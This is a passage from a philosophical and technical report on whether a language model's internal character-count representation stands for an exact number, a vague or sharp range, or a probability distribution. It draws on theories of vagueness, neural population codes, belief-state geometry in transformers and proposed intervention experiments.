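Nanay argues that we need determinable contents whatever we think about confidence. He holds, citing Stazicker, that peripheral vision can attribute only very determinable properties. Attention tends to make the represented properties more determinate. Someone may see an office telephone only as light-coloured until they attend to its colour, and may then see its exact shade. If so, the range that a state represents can narrow while the object stays the same.

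A language model's representation of a count might also become more specific from layer to layer, much as the dress goes from reddish to scarlet. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for individual counts, and these respond to narrower ranges of counts in later layers. Perhaps the state goes from "about 57" to "about 60" and then to "60". But the probes would behave the same way if every state represented an exact count and only the noise decreased.

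John Morrison, who argues that perception involves confidence, objects that representing a determinable means treating all its determinates alike, whereas at dusk some shades of the dress seem more likely than others. Nanay replies with the example of an armchair described only as red. Someone who pictures it will favour some shades over others, depending on the armchairs they have seen. Representing a determinable therefore doesn't require treating all its determinates as equally likely.

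The reply works if the preference for some shades comes from memory rather than from the representation of the armchair as red. If the state itself represents some shades as likelier than others, Nanay's view is hard to distinguish from the view that the state represents probabilities.

Other objections to inexact perceptual contents concern conscious experience. Du (2025), in *The Unity and Plurality of Vague Perception*, argues that neither determinable contents nor confidence captures what vague experiences are like. Perkins and Bayne, in *Representationalism and the Problem of Vagueness*, argue that perceptual representation can't be vague if consciousness is precise and as closely connected to perceptual representation as many philosophers believe. Such objections apply to a network only if it has experiences, but we can ask where a range ends whether or not it does.

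### Where does the range end?

Interpreting a point as a range replaces one exact number with two, so it can still give the state more precision than the facts support, which is what it is supposed to avoid. Suppose a point has a reading of 57, and readings at that count have a spread of 6. One spread either side gives a range from 51 to 63, and two give a range from 45 to 69. Nothing about the point makes one range more correct than the other.

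The choice of range width affects how often the network counts as right. If its errors follow a normal distribution, a range extending one standard deviation either side of its estimate includes the true count about 68% of the time, and a range extending two includes it about 95% of the time. With a wide enough range, the network would almost never be wrong, even though its activations and line breaks would be the same.

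The spread also depends on which inputs the researcher groups together. In the earlier example of prose and computer code, the range within one spread of 57 would be 55 to 59 for prose alone and roughly 53 to 61 for prose and code together.

If a state also indicated its precision, that could determine the range it represents. Gallistel holds that brains represent numbers with a significand and an exponent, much as in scientific notation, and that this format conveys precision as well as magnitude. By the usual rounding convention, 5.7 × 10¹ covers values from 56.5 to 57.5, while 6 × 10¹ covers values from 55 to 65. A point on a smooth curve has no last digit, so some other feature of a network's state would have to indicate precision. Later layers would also have to use that feature in a way that set the limit at 65 rather than 64 or 70.

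The edges of a range could also be part of the mechanism. Ball describes Dehaene and Changeux's four-layer network model of the approximate number system. The first layer records the sizes and positions of objects, the second separates size from position, and the third adds up the activity regardless of size, so more objects produce more activity. Each unit in the fourth layer responds only when the third layer's activity is between a lower and an upper bound.

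These bounds are sharp, but they apply to activity. Suppose the bounds for one unit match the average activity for 51 and 63 objects. Because of noise, 65 objects will sometimes produce the activity typical of 62, and the unit will respond. The bounds alone don't determine whether the unit represents 51 to 63 objects and responded in error, or represents a wider range.

### Differences that change behaviour

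One way to find the edges of a range is to ask which differences matter to behaviour. If a system can't tell 57 from 60, perhaps its state for 57 covers 60 too. But as the previous section explained, accuracy doesn't suddenly drop to chance as two numbers get closer. We therefore have to choose how accurate a comparison must be to count as telling them apart. On the logarithmic scale with a Weber fraction of 0.10, that choice changes the range a great deal:

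| Accuracy needed to count as telling a number from 57 | Numbers too close to 57 |
|---|---|
| 55% | 56 to 58 |
| 75% | 52 to 62 |
| 90% | 48 to 68 |
| 99% | 42 to 79 |

Psychologists often use 75% correct, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. This standard is convenient for comparing people or experiments, but it isn't a fact about what people's states represent.

In a network, the smallest difference that has an effect can be far smaller than in an animal. A researcher can move an activation along the curve by a hundredth of a character, keep everything else the same and run the later layers again. If those layers respond smoothly, the probability of a line break will change slightly. By this standard, the range around 57 would be so narrow that calling it a range would hardly differ from calling it an exact value.

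We could instead treat two character counts as different only when they change the model's decision about whether to break the line. If a line holds at most 66 characters and the next word needs eight, the decision should change between 58 and 59. If the next word needs five, it should change between 61 and 62. These edges are sharp, but they depend on the next word. If they were the edges of the represented range, the same count state would represent one range before a long word and another before a short one.

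### The tolerance of the task

The edges might instead depend on how much error the task allows. Suppose no word needs more than 11 characters, including the space. If a line holds at most 150 characters, any word fits at every count up to 139, so a state with a reading of 57 could be wrong by more than 80 characters without causing a bad decision. If the line holds at most 66 characters, an error of one character can cause one.

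The task would therefore give the same state a very wide range in one text and a narrow one in another. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the line width on a separate curve, so its count state can be the same in both texts. A defender could average over all the texts in which the model uses the count, but would still have to say how many bad decisions are too many.

Animals face a similar problem. A monkey choosing between two bushes loses little if it picks the bush with 57 berries over one with 60, but more if it picks 57 over 80. The loss grows gradually with the difference, so no particular number of berries separates a good enough estimate from a bad one.

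### Evolutionary and training history

Training history seems more promising, because it could distinguish the counts that a state is for from those that merely happen to produce it. In the simplest version, a state's range includes every count that produced it during training, so rare, large errors would widen the range. If a million training lines produced states with a reading of 57, and the Weber fraction was 0.10, the shortest line would have about 35 characters and the longest more than 90. More training text would extend the range further, even if the network's weights had stopped changing.

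A better version drops the arbitrary percentage and includes only the counts for which using the state helped the network. But whether the state helped depends on what the network would have done without it. If its best guess would otherwise have been 40 characters, a reading of 57 is closer to the truth on any line of 49 characters or more, including a line of 140. The range would then begin at 49 and have no upper edge.

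A different comparison would give a different range. Training doesn't record such a comparison, and the weights it adjusts produce the states for every count. Evolution similarly acts on the whole system for estimating number, rather than on the state for 57 separately.

Behaviour, tasks and history all limit what range is reasonable. For example, none of them supports the claim that a state with a reading of 57 represents 10 to 20 characters. But on a smooth curve they don't favour 51 to 63 over 50 to 64. This is a serious problem for sharp ranges but less serious for vague ones, since "about 57" can exclude 15 without having an exact limit.

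### From 57 to 80 in small steps

The ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites, assumes that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying this assumption repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Two versions of this argument can be made about feature manifolds, and only one of them distinguishes vague ranges from sharp ones.

In one version, the states change from step to step, along the points on the curve for 57, 58, 59 and so on up to 80. With a Weber fraction of 0.10, a single comparison between neighbouring points is only about 54–55% accurate. If two points represent the same thing whenever no single comparison reliably separates them, then the points for 57 and 58 have the same content, and so do those for 58 and 59. After 23 such steps, the points for 57 and 80 must also have the same content. But the system can tell 57 from 80 about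 99% of the time.

This argument shows that being hard to tell apart isn't the same as having the same content. If A has the same content as B, and B has the same content as C, then A has the same content as C. But A can be hard to tell from B, and B from C, even when A and C are easy to tell apart. An experimenter could also separate 57 from 58 indirectly, by comparing each with 63. The comparison would be right about 76% of the time for 57 and 72% for 58, a difference that would show up over enough trials.

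Sharp ranges are compatible with all this. If each point represents everything within 10% of its reading, the range shifts a little at every step, from about 51–63 at the start to 72–88 at the end. If the points fall into fixed groups, such as 50–59 and 60–69, most steps leave the content unchanged, but the step from 59 to 60 changes it completely. On either view, neighbouring points can have different contents even if a single comparison hardly ever reveals the difference.

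In the other version, the state stays the same and the line changes:

1. A state with a reading of 57 is correct about a line of 57 characters.
2. If it is correct about a line of some length, it is also correct about a line with one more character.
3. It is therefore correct about a line of 80 characters.

If the point represents an exact value, premise 2 fails at the first step, because the state is wrong about a line of 58 characters. If it represents a sharp range, premise 2 fails later. For a range of 51 to 63, the state is right about a line of 63 characters and wrong about a line of 64. The lack of any fact that selects 63 as the limit matters most here, because a defender of sharp ranges has to accept that one extra character makes the state wrong.

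If the range is vague, the state is right about a line of 60, say, and wrong about a line of 80, and for some lines in between it is unsettled whether the state is right. Even if we call these cases borderline, Premise 2 has to fail somewhere, because otherwise the state would also be right about a line of 80. Theories of vagueness differ over how it fails.

### Sharp edges that nobody can know

According to epistemicism, vague words have sharp limits, but we can't know where they are. A heap, for example, would stop being a heap at an exact number of grains. For the line-breaking model, this would mean that some count, such as 63, is the last one for which the state is correct.

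The weights, the training and the way later layers use the state would together have to determine that limit. Epistemicists often say we don't know the limits of "heap" because millions of people use the word in complex ways, and a small change in their usage could move the limit without anyone noticing. A network is easier to study because researchers can inspect every weight and rerun every computation, but they could know all these facts and still not know whether the limit was 63 or 64.

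An epistemicist can say their ignorance is about how the facts about the network determine its content. That is consistent, but it leaves the limit with no explanatory use. If another training run moved the limit from 63 to 64 without changing any line breaks, the difference would explain nothing about the network.

### Several acceptable ranges

According to supervaluationism, a vague word has several acceptable sharpenings, which are precise limits compatible with how people use the word. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither otherwise.

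Suppose the acceptable ranges for a reading of 57 extend from one to two spreads on each side, so the narrowest is 51 to 63 and the widest is 45 to 69. The state is correct about a line of 60 because every acceptable range includes 60. It is incorrect about a line of 80 because none of them includes 80. It is neither correct nor incorrect about a line of 66 because only some of them include 66.

Premise 2 of the argument is false on every sharpening, because each sharpening gives the range a last count. But no count is the last one on every sharpening, so nobody can point to the step where the premise fails, even though it must be false.

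For this to be true of a network, the facts about its training and use would have to rule out some ranges and leave several others. The search for edges seems to have found this, so supervaluationism fits the problem well. But 45 and 69 are themselves exact limits. If nothing makes 63 rather than 64 the edge of a range, it is unclear what could make 69 rather than 70 the limit of the acceptable ranges. A supervaluationist can reply that it is also vague which ranges are acceptable, but the same question then arises about the limits of that vagueness.

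### Degrees of correctness

A third theory allows a statement to be partly true. A state's correctness would then fall gradually as the true count moved away from its reading. One possible rule is

correctness(n) = exp(−(n − 57)² / (2 × 6²)),

where n is the true count. The state would be fully correct about a line of 57, correct to degree 0.88 about a line of 60, and correct to degree 0.14 about a line of 69. For a line of 80, the degree would be less than 0.001. No single extra character reduces the degree by more than about 0.10, so each step of premise 2 looks almost true, but the losses add up.

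Ball mentions a similar view as a possible reply for Clarke and Beck, who could say that ANS states are accurate to different degrees rather than simply true or false. In a network, these degrees would have to correspond to something that varies gradually, such as how well the model's decisions turn out when the true count differs from the reading. The degrees are not probabilities, so a state that is correct to degree 0.88 about a 60-character line does not represent an 88% chance that the line has 60 characters.

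Degrees of correctness avoid a sudden change from right to wrong, but they require even more exact numbers than an interval does. Changing the rule's spread from 6 to 7 would raise the degree for a line of 60 from 0.88 to 0.91. If nothing about the network makes 63 rather than 64 the edge of a range, then probably nothing makes 0.88 rather than 0.91 the correct degree. The rule is more believable as a model of gradual correctness than as an exact account of it.

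### Vague content and unsettled content

A note that reads "about 57 characters" has a vague content, and everyone can agree on what that content is. A smudged note might read "57" or "58". Each candidate is exact, but it may be unsettled which of them the note expresses. (With a real note, the writer's intention might settle it. A network has no writer to ask.)

For the same line, a state can be correct in one case and wrong in the other. Suppose a line has 60 characters. A state that represents "about 57" may well be correct. If it is unsettled whether a state represents exactly 57 or exactly 58, the state is wrong, because both values are wrong. The last section's problem of choosing between 57, 58 and 57.9 as the exact content was of the second kind, so it doesn't by itself support a range.

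A state with vague content is harder to distinguish from one whose precise content is unsettled when the candidate contents are ranges. Suppose it is unsettled whether a state represents 51 to 63 or 45 to 69. The state is correct about a line of 60 on both candidates, but nothing settles whether it is correct about a line of 66. Supervaluationism gives the same verdicts for a state that represents "about 57". On that theory, a state with vague content may just be one whose precise content is unsettled among several candidates.

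Some philosophers would welcome that result. *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception* (2012) argues that there are no vague properties. If so, a state that represents a line as having about 57 characters must attribute a precise property to it, such as having 51 to 63 characters or having 45 to 69, and it is vague which one.

It can also be unsettled whether a state represents an exact value or a range. If the candidates are "exactly 57" and "51 to 63", the state is correct about a line of 57 and wrong about a line of 70 on either candidate. It is correct about the line of 60 in the running example only if it represents the range.

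## Does a point represent a probability distribution?

If a point represents a probability distribution, a state with a reading of 57 represents how likely each count is. If the probabilities follow a normal curve centred on 57 with a standard deviation of 6, a line of 57 characters gets about 6.6%, a line of 60 gets 5.9% and a line of 80 gets less than 0.01%. There is no cutoff between counts that fit and counts that don't. But the state has to specify a width as well as a best estimate. If states are to represent some lines as harder to judge than others, those with the same best estimate must also be able to specify different widths.

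### Population codes

In 2006, Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget proposed probabilistic population codes, a detailed theory of how brain activity could represent a probability distribution. Echeveste and Lengyel (2018) explain in *The Redemption of Noise* that, in this theory, the variability of neurons is part of how the brain encodes probabilities and computes with them, rather than a nuisance.

In a simple version, each neuron i has a preferred count sᵢ and fires most when the true count n is close to it. Its average number of spikes is

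fᵢ(n) = g × exp(−(n − sᵢ)² / (2t²)).

Here t is the tuning width, and g is the gain, which measures how strongly all the neurons respond on this occasion. A brighter display might raise the gain. The number of spikes, rᵢ, follows a Poisson distribution with mean fᵢ(n), so its probability is fᵢ(n)^rᵢ × e^(−fᵢ(n)) / rᵢ!.

If the neurons vary independently, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add:

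ln p(r|n) = Σ rᵢ ln fᵢ(n) − Σ fᵢ(n) + constant.

When the preferred counts are evenly and closely spaced, the sum of the fᵢ(n) is about the same for every n, because changing n only shifts the response to other neurons. Leaving out everything that doesn't depend on n gives

ln p(r|n) = −Σ rᵢ(n − sᵢ)² / (2t²) + constant.

Suppose that all counts are equally probable beforehand (a flat prior). Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, the distribution over counts in light of the spikes, with this same shape. It is a normal distribution with

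mean = Σ rᵢsᵢ / Σ rᵢ and variance = t² / Σ rᵢ.

The mean is the average of the preferred counts, weighted by activity, and the variance shrinks as total activity grows. For example, suppose t is 12 and four neurons with preferred counts of 45, 54, 60 and 69 fire one spike each. The mean is 57 and the spread is 12/√4, or 6. If each neuron fires four spikes instead, the mean is still 57 but the spread falls to 12/√16, or 3.

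The gain has dropped out of the result. An observer doesn't need to know whether the display was bright or dim, because the total activity carries the relevant information. A position on the character-count curve lacked this, since the same position went with a spread of 3 or 6 depending on noise that the observer had to know separately. (The observer of the neurons still has to know their tuning widths and that their firing is Poisson.)

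Such a code also makes it easy to combine evidence. Suppose sight produces 4 spikes with an average preferred count of 54, and hearing produces 12 with an average of 58. Adding the spikes gives 16 with an average of 57 and a spread of 3, as Bayes' rule requires for two independent pieces of evidence.

Number-sensitive neurons in monkeys have tuning curves of roughly constant width on a logarithmic scale, so the same derivation applies to ln(n). With a tuning width of 0.2 and four spikes, the spread of ln(n) is 0.1, so the spread of n is about 10% of n, as in Weber's law. Sixteen spikes would halve that to 5%. On this theory, the Weber fraction depends on the number of spikes, so it can change from one occasion to the next in the same animal.

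The breadth of the activity and the width of the distribution are different things. In the example, the active neurons have preferred counts from 45 to 69 whether the spread is 6 or 3, and only the amount of activity differs. Halberda's separate confidence signal, by contrast, is the breadth of the activity.

The formula also depends on the neurons being independent. If every neuron had a twin that always fired with it, the four spikes would become eight and the formula would give a spread of 4.2, though the evidence would be no better.

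Representing several quantities at once is harder because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. *How the brain might work* (2017) proposes that the brain uses fewer neurons by encoding only the direct interactions between variables.

In other theories, it takes many states to represent a distribution. *Distributed Bayesian Computation and Self-Organized Learning in Sheets of Spiking Neurons* contrasts distributional codes with sample-based codes, in which each momentary state is a single sample and the distribution is given by how often different states occur over time. A single point would then stand for one value. This account fits a language model's character count poorly, because the state at a given token doesn't vary between runs on the same text.

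### Why one dimension is not enough

The population code can represent different widths because its state varies in more than one way, whereas a position u on a one-dimensional curve varies in only one. Anything that a readout gets from the position alone is a function of u, including the mean m(u) and the spread s(u). If each mean occurs at only one position, the mean determines the position and therefore the spread.

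The curve can therefore represent a family of distributions whose spread s is determined by the mean m, such as s = 0.10 × m. The point for 57 would then represent a distribution with mean 57 and spread 5.7 on every line, however hard the line was to judge. But each point could equally well represent an exact value, so the curve alone gives no reason to prefer distributions.

A curve could represent more than one spread for the same mean by winding back and forth, so that it passed a mean of 57 once with a spread of 3 and again with a spread of 6. But each mean would still have only a discrete set of spreads, and a little noise could push the activation from one strand of the curve to the next. For the mean and spread to vary independently and continuously, the states have to form a two-dimensional surface.

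In the population code, that dimension is distance from the origin. If we treat each neuron's spike count as a coordinate, the average responses at one gain trace a curve. Quadrupling the gain moves every point on the curve four times as far from the origin, so the curves for all gains form a cone-like surface. A point's direction from the origin gives the mean of the distribution, and its distance gives the spread.

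Gurnee and colleagues' proposal has the same structure, with the length of the projected activation as the model's confidence. However, many language models, including the Llama models, rescale the whole activation vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. This removes the total length but keeps the proportions, so the share of the vector that lies in the count's dimensions could still represent confidence.

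A state could also encode width by lying off the curve. Suppose that an activation is the average of the curve's points, weighted by their probabilities:

h = Σ p(n) x(n).

On a straight line with even spacing, this average depends only on the distribution's mean, so it doesn't reveal the width. But if the curve bends, the average lies inside the bend, and it lies further inside when the distribution is wider.

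For a circle, we can calculate how far inside the curve the average lies. If the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of s radians, the average's distance from the centre is e^(−s²/2) times the radius. When 150 characters make one full turn, roughly as T-Tech found in Llama-3.1-8B, a standard deviation of 3 characters puts the average at 99% of the radius, and 6 characters puts it at 97%. Noise could easily hide a difference that small. If 30 characters made a full turn, the figures would be 82% and 45%, so a curve that twists as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's could make the distribution's width much easier to detect.

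Even then, a few dimensions can't represent every possible distribution. Specifying an arbitrary distribution over 150 counts takes 149 numbers, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve lies mostly within six dimensions. The 150 probabilities that Gurnee and colleagues' probes produce are therefore far from independent. At most, the curve's main dimensions could specify a distribution from a restricted family, such as normal distributions with different means and spreads.

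### Belief states in small transformers

Networks trained on artificial data give the clearest examples of activations that vary as probabilities do. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

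One of their examples repeats three steps: emit a 0, emit a 1, then emit a 0 or 1 at random. An observer who doesn't know which step is next starts by giving each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. The "emit 1" step is twice as likely to have produced it as the random step, so the random step comes next with probability 2/3 and the "emit 0" step with probability 1/3. If the next token is another 1, only the random step could have produced it, so the observer becomes certain that a 0 will follow.

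The list of probabilities is the observer's belief state, η. After a token x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where T(x) is a matrix with the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state and the centre for equal probabilities. For a process called Mess3, an ideal observer's belief states form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map a transformer's 64-dimensional activations onto the ideal observer's probabilities, and the mapped points formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the map to only 20% of the data, the fractal still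 appeared in the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the mapped points collapsed to the centre.

Another process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The distances between belief states in the activations matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The activations preserved differences between belief states that matter only for later tokens, although Shai and colleagues had to combine all the transformer's layers to find them.

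These results show that training to predict tokens can produce states in which confidence varies independently of the best guess. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm by which attention could update beliefs inside the triangle. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) expresses the probability of any continuation as a weighted sum of the belief state's entries. Storing those entries linearly would therefore make predictions easy to compute, which may explain why training produces these states.

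The results are less direct evidence about continuous magnitudes. A distribution over three hidden states needs only two dimensions, but the same layout would need 149 for 150 character counts and infinitely many for a duration, which can take any value. A network that estimates a magnitude would have to compress the distribution, perhaps to a mean and a spread, and experiments with a few discrete states can't show whether it does.

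A network that tracks several quantities can use fewer dimensions by storing its belief about each one separately. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that when two interacting processes start out uncorrelated, an ideal observer's joint belief always splits into two separate beliefs, so a network can store only those without losing information. For two quantities with ten values each, that takes 18 dimensions instead of 99. Storing them separately would lose information if the errors were correlated, for example if a model tended to underestimate both the character count and the line width on the same text.

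### A search in a full-sized model

Such layouts are much harder to identify in natural text, which has no known hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for triangles and similar shapes in Google's Gemma-2-9B by grouping features that write to similar directions, and picked out 13 candidates.

A triangle can appear even if the model isn't representing a mixture of alternatives, because several features may cover different parts of the same space. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. If a state is a mixture, its full set of coordinates should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test in at least one of two conditions, and none of three random control groups did.

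Levinson then pushed activations towards particular corners and checked whether the text changed to match. Only one of the five also did well on this test. It seemed to track grammatical person and scored 0.42, but one of the control groups scored 0.36, and a second model couldn't reliably recognise the text belonging to one of its corners. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

Tiling also makes Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count ambiguous. When two features with overlapping ranges are equally active, their activity doesn't determine whether the state gives equal probability to the two ranges or just places the count where they overlap.

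### Distributions over predicted numbers

Two studies come closer to magnitudes by having language models continue series of numbers. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so its output gives a probability for each. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the distribution the numbers came from.

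When Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread at 100, the activations traced a curve. When they varied the spread from 20 to 200 and kept the mean at 500, the activations traced a second curve at right angles to the first. This is the second dimension that the geometric argument requires.

The mean and spread of the model's predictions also changed at different speeds. In one series, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1000 numbers while the spread stayed at 100. The predicted mean soon adjusted to the change, but the predicted spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

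Sarfati and colleagues also moved activations from the region for 300 towards the region for 700. When they moved them in a straight line until the predicted mean was 500, the predictions became much too wide. When they followed the curve, the spread stayed close to 100. A bent curve would explain this, since the midpoint of a straight line between two of its points lies off the curve. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two original distributions would have a mean of 500 and a spread of about 224. However, the researchers made these changes in the last layer, whose activations the model converts directly into output probabilities, so the experiment shows how the geometry maps onto predictions but not whether earlier layers compute with the spread.

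The spread of a series is also different from uncertainty about its mean. Someone can be certain that a die is fair and still give each face a probability of 1/6. Llama's state might likewise represent two exact values, a mean of 500 and a variability of 100. The widening after the jump looks more like uncertainty, since the spread of the series hadn't changed. But a model that only measured the variability of recent numbers would also give a wide spread while those numbers included some around 300 and some around 700.

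Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tested whether a model's activations carry a whole predictive distribution before it writes a number. They used Llama-2-7B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. For each series, they sampled 100 continuations and trained probes to predict the mean, the median and seven quantiles of those samples from the model's activations at the end of the series. (A quantile is a value below which a given share of the samples falls.)

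On artificial series, the probes predicted the number's order of magnitude with over 90% accuracy. Their 50% intervals contained 48–53% of the model's samples, and their 90% intervals contained about 91%. The activations therefore carry information about digits the model has not yet written, including how much those digits vary across samples.

The probes did worse on new kinds of data. On real-world series from datasets outside their training data, their 90% intervals contained only 82% of the samples. The intervals from probes trained only on artificial series contained 68%.

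These probes were nonlinear networks that combined the activations of eight layers, so they could have calculated the spread from other information. For example, the model gives scattered predictions when a series is noisy, so a probe that detected how noisy the series was could predict the scatter even if the model did not represent its uncertainty separately. The drop in coverage on new data would fit that explanation, but it would also fit if the model did represent its uncertainty and the probes had learned to decode it in only one setting.

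In both studies, the distribution is over a number the model is about to predict. The character count is a property of text the model has already processed, and neither study shows that a model represents a distribution over that kind of quantity.

### The dispute over probabilistic perception

Philosophers and vision scientists disagree about whether human perception represents probabilities. Morrison (2016), in *Perceptual Confidence*, argues that perceptual experiences assign degrees of confidence. In his example, someone watches a figure approach. From far away it looks like it could be Isaac, at fifty metres it looks like it's probably Isaac, and at a few metres it's plainly Isaac. Morrison thinks the degree of confidence increases in the experience itself, as well as in the viewer's belief.

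In *Visual Confidences and Direct Perceptual Justification*, Munton defends the related view that a visual state consists of a content and a degree of confidence in that content. She argues that this explains how seeing something can strongly justify a belief about it in good conditions but only weakly in bad ones.

In *If perception is probabilistic, why does it not seem probabilistic?*, Block (2018) objects that conscious perception doesn't normally reflect the full range of probabilities that probabilistic theories of perception attribute to it. One of his examples is the brain area MT, where each neuron responds to a broad range of motion directions.

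One reply to the example is that broad activity in the population code doesn't imply great uncertainty. With t = 12 and 1600 spikes, the spread of the distribution is only 0.3, even though neurons with preferred counts 12 away from the true count still fire often. So under good conditions, a probabilistic state could contain almost no uncertainty for experience to reflect. This reply doesn't work for a brief flash of dots, where estimates vary a lot.

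Nave (2021), in *Visual experience in the predictive brain is univocal, but indeterminate*, distinguishes two senses in which experience can be determinate. It may present just one state of affairs, or it may present things in full detail. As the title indicates, she holds that experience is determinate only in the first sense. A flash of dots might then look like a single collection of about 57, which favours the view that the experience represents a range rather than a probability distribution. Siegel likewise allows that some experiences are states of uncertainty but argues that none has a probabilistic structure.

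Denison (2017) raises a different objection to Morrison, that confidence requires categories. A perception can include confidence that the figure is Isaac only if figures have already been sorted into Isaac and others, and she thinks only fast, automatic sorting could do this. For character counts, the whole numbers already provide categories. For durations, the probability of any exact value is zero, so a confidence would have to attach to a range, such as 55 to 60 seconds, which again raises the question of what fixes the range's edges. A probability density over all durations doesn't need these edges, but it isn't a confidence in any one category.

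Block's objection concerns conscious experience, and perception could involve probabilities that never reach consciousness. In a commentary on Nick Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Steven Gross discusses evidence for probabilities in perceptual processing and asks whether they belong to a state's content or to something like an attitude. If they are part of the content, a state could represent a 70% chance that the line has at most 60 characters. On the other view, the state represents the line as having at most 60 characters, and 70% is the degree of confidence in that content. Gross argues that one can answer a challenge from Block on either view.

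If probabilities belong to the attitude, the contents of a character-count state could be exact counts, each held with a different degree of confidence. The distribution reading would then be closer to the exact-value reading than it first appears. Whether probabilities belong to the attitude or to the content may also affect what could make a state wrong. Morrison accepts that on his view experiences have no objective accuracy conditions, whereas a state whose content is about chances is correct if the chances are as it represents them.

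Rahnev, Block and colleagues (2021) brought together two supporters and two sceptics of probabilistic perception, the claim that the brain represents probability distributions over states of the world. They note that the claim seems simple, but that researchers disagree substantially about what it means and how to test it.

### From decoding to representing

Anyone who knows how noisy a neural state is can decode a probability distribution from it, whatever the state represents. Yet many arguments for probabilistic representation start from the fact that researchers can do this. Suppose a thermometer reads 30 °C, and a meteorologist knows from past records that its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C. With a flat prior, she can calculate that the temperature has about a 68% chance of being between 29 °C and 31 °C. The thermometer doesn't represent that distribution,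 because she got the width from her records. A reading of 30 °C would look the same if the standard deviation were 2 °C.

The result also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. If an activation has a reading of 57 and a spread of 6, a flat prior gives a posterior with a mean of 57 and the same spread. If the observer instead knows that line lengths in this text follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a spread of 8, the posterior has a mean of about 51 and a spread of 4.8. Both calculations are correct, so if the state represents a distribution, something about the network must determine which of the two, if either, it represents.

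Total activity in a population code makes a stronger case than the thermometer because it changes with the reliability of each estimate. But it may represent something else that correlates with reliability. In vision, bright displays produce more activity and better estimates, so the total could represent brightness. In a language model, the part of the vector that seems to encode confidence might only track the number of tokens in the line, since more tokens allow more errors to build up. Even if such a signal gives some reason to doubt an estimate, the point may still represent a single value, just as a note with 57 written in shaky handwriting represents only 57.

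If states represent distributions, they should be able to represent the wrong ones, so a state can't simply represent whatever distribution an ideal observer could decode from it. Suppose the true spread for a line is 6, but the model breaks lines as though it were 3. It would be natural to say that the model represents its count with too much confidence. A fully informed observer would take that overconfidence into account and calculate a spread of 6. If states always represented the distribution this observer would calculate, they could never represent a count with too much confidence.

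A network could meet this condition if some feature of its state represented the width and later layers used it that way, even when it was wrong. It might still be unclear whether the state represented a distribution or an exact count with a separate confidence signal. Suppose a line holds at most 66 characters and the next word needs eight, so the word fits if the count is 58 or less. Under a normal distribution around 57, the probability that the word fits is about 69% if the standard deviation is 3 and 60% if it is 6. An exact count of 57 implies that the word fits, and a confidence signal adds only how far to trust that answer. To represent a distribution, the state therefore has to determine the probability that the count falls on either side of any limit, which requires more than a best estimate and a degree of trust.

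## Which experiments could decide between the readings?

Experiments need to show how the rest of the network uses a point. A better probe can't settle what the point represents, because researchers can train probes to extract an exact count, a range or a set of probabilities from the same activation. They could instead shift the point slightly along the curve, move it off the curve, give the network two conflicting estimates, or penalize some errors more than others.

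### What later stages use

These experiments rely on the principle that a state's content should match what the system's later stages use, rather than everything an outside probe can extract. This report calls it the use principle. By this principle, if later layers treat 57 and 58 alike in every context, the state doesn't distinguish them, even if a probe can. Likewise, the state doesn't represent the width of a range or distribution if a probe can decode that width but no later layer responds to it.

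In Zhu and colleagues' addition experiment, a probe could read the size of a whole number, but the model used only the number's last digit. The choice of layer also matters. Cacioli found that the layer with the clearest logarithmic spacing had little effect on Llama's answers.

One objection to the principle is that a state can carry information that nothing uses. For example, a language model may keep a character count at every token, although the count matters only near the end of a line. A defender can reply that the principle is about how later layers would use the state in contexts where they do use it, such as near the end of a line.

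Misuse is a harder problem. If a clerk misreads "57" as "51", the number on the note is still 57. But if a state's content were whatever later layers treated it as, they could never use it wrongly. The principle therefore has to refer to typical use across the kinds of text that training rewarded, which brings back some of the difficulties of finding a range's edges in training history.

Many attention heads read the same activation vector, and they may also use it differently. One might in effect round the count while another responds smoothly to it. Then either the vector represents something different for each head, or something other than use must determine which head's use settles what it represents. For these reasons, the use principle is better at ruling readings out than at picking one.

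### Small shifts along the curve

Suppose again that a line holds at most 66 characters and the next word needs eight, so the word fits if the count is 58 or less. A researcher takes an activation with a reading of 57 and moves it along the curve by a small amount δ,

h′ = h − x(57) + x(57 + δ),

then records the probability of a line break as δ rises from 0 to 3 in steps of, say, 0.05. The readings differ in the response they lead us to expect:

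| What the point represents | Expected response | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact whole number | Flat, with a jump at 58.5 | A smooth slope |
| A range from a fixed set, such as 50–59 or 60–69 | Flat, with a jump between 59 and 60 | Any change between 57 and 58 |
| A range that shifts with the point | Slope | Flat stretches between jumps |
| A probability distribution | Slope | Flat stretches between jumps |

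If the point can represent any real number, the response could change gradually or in a single jump, depending on how later layers use the value.

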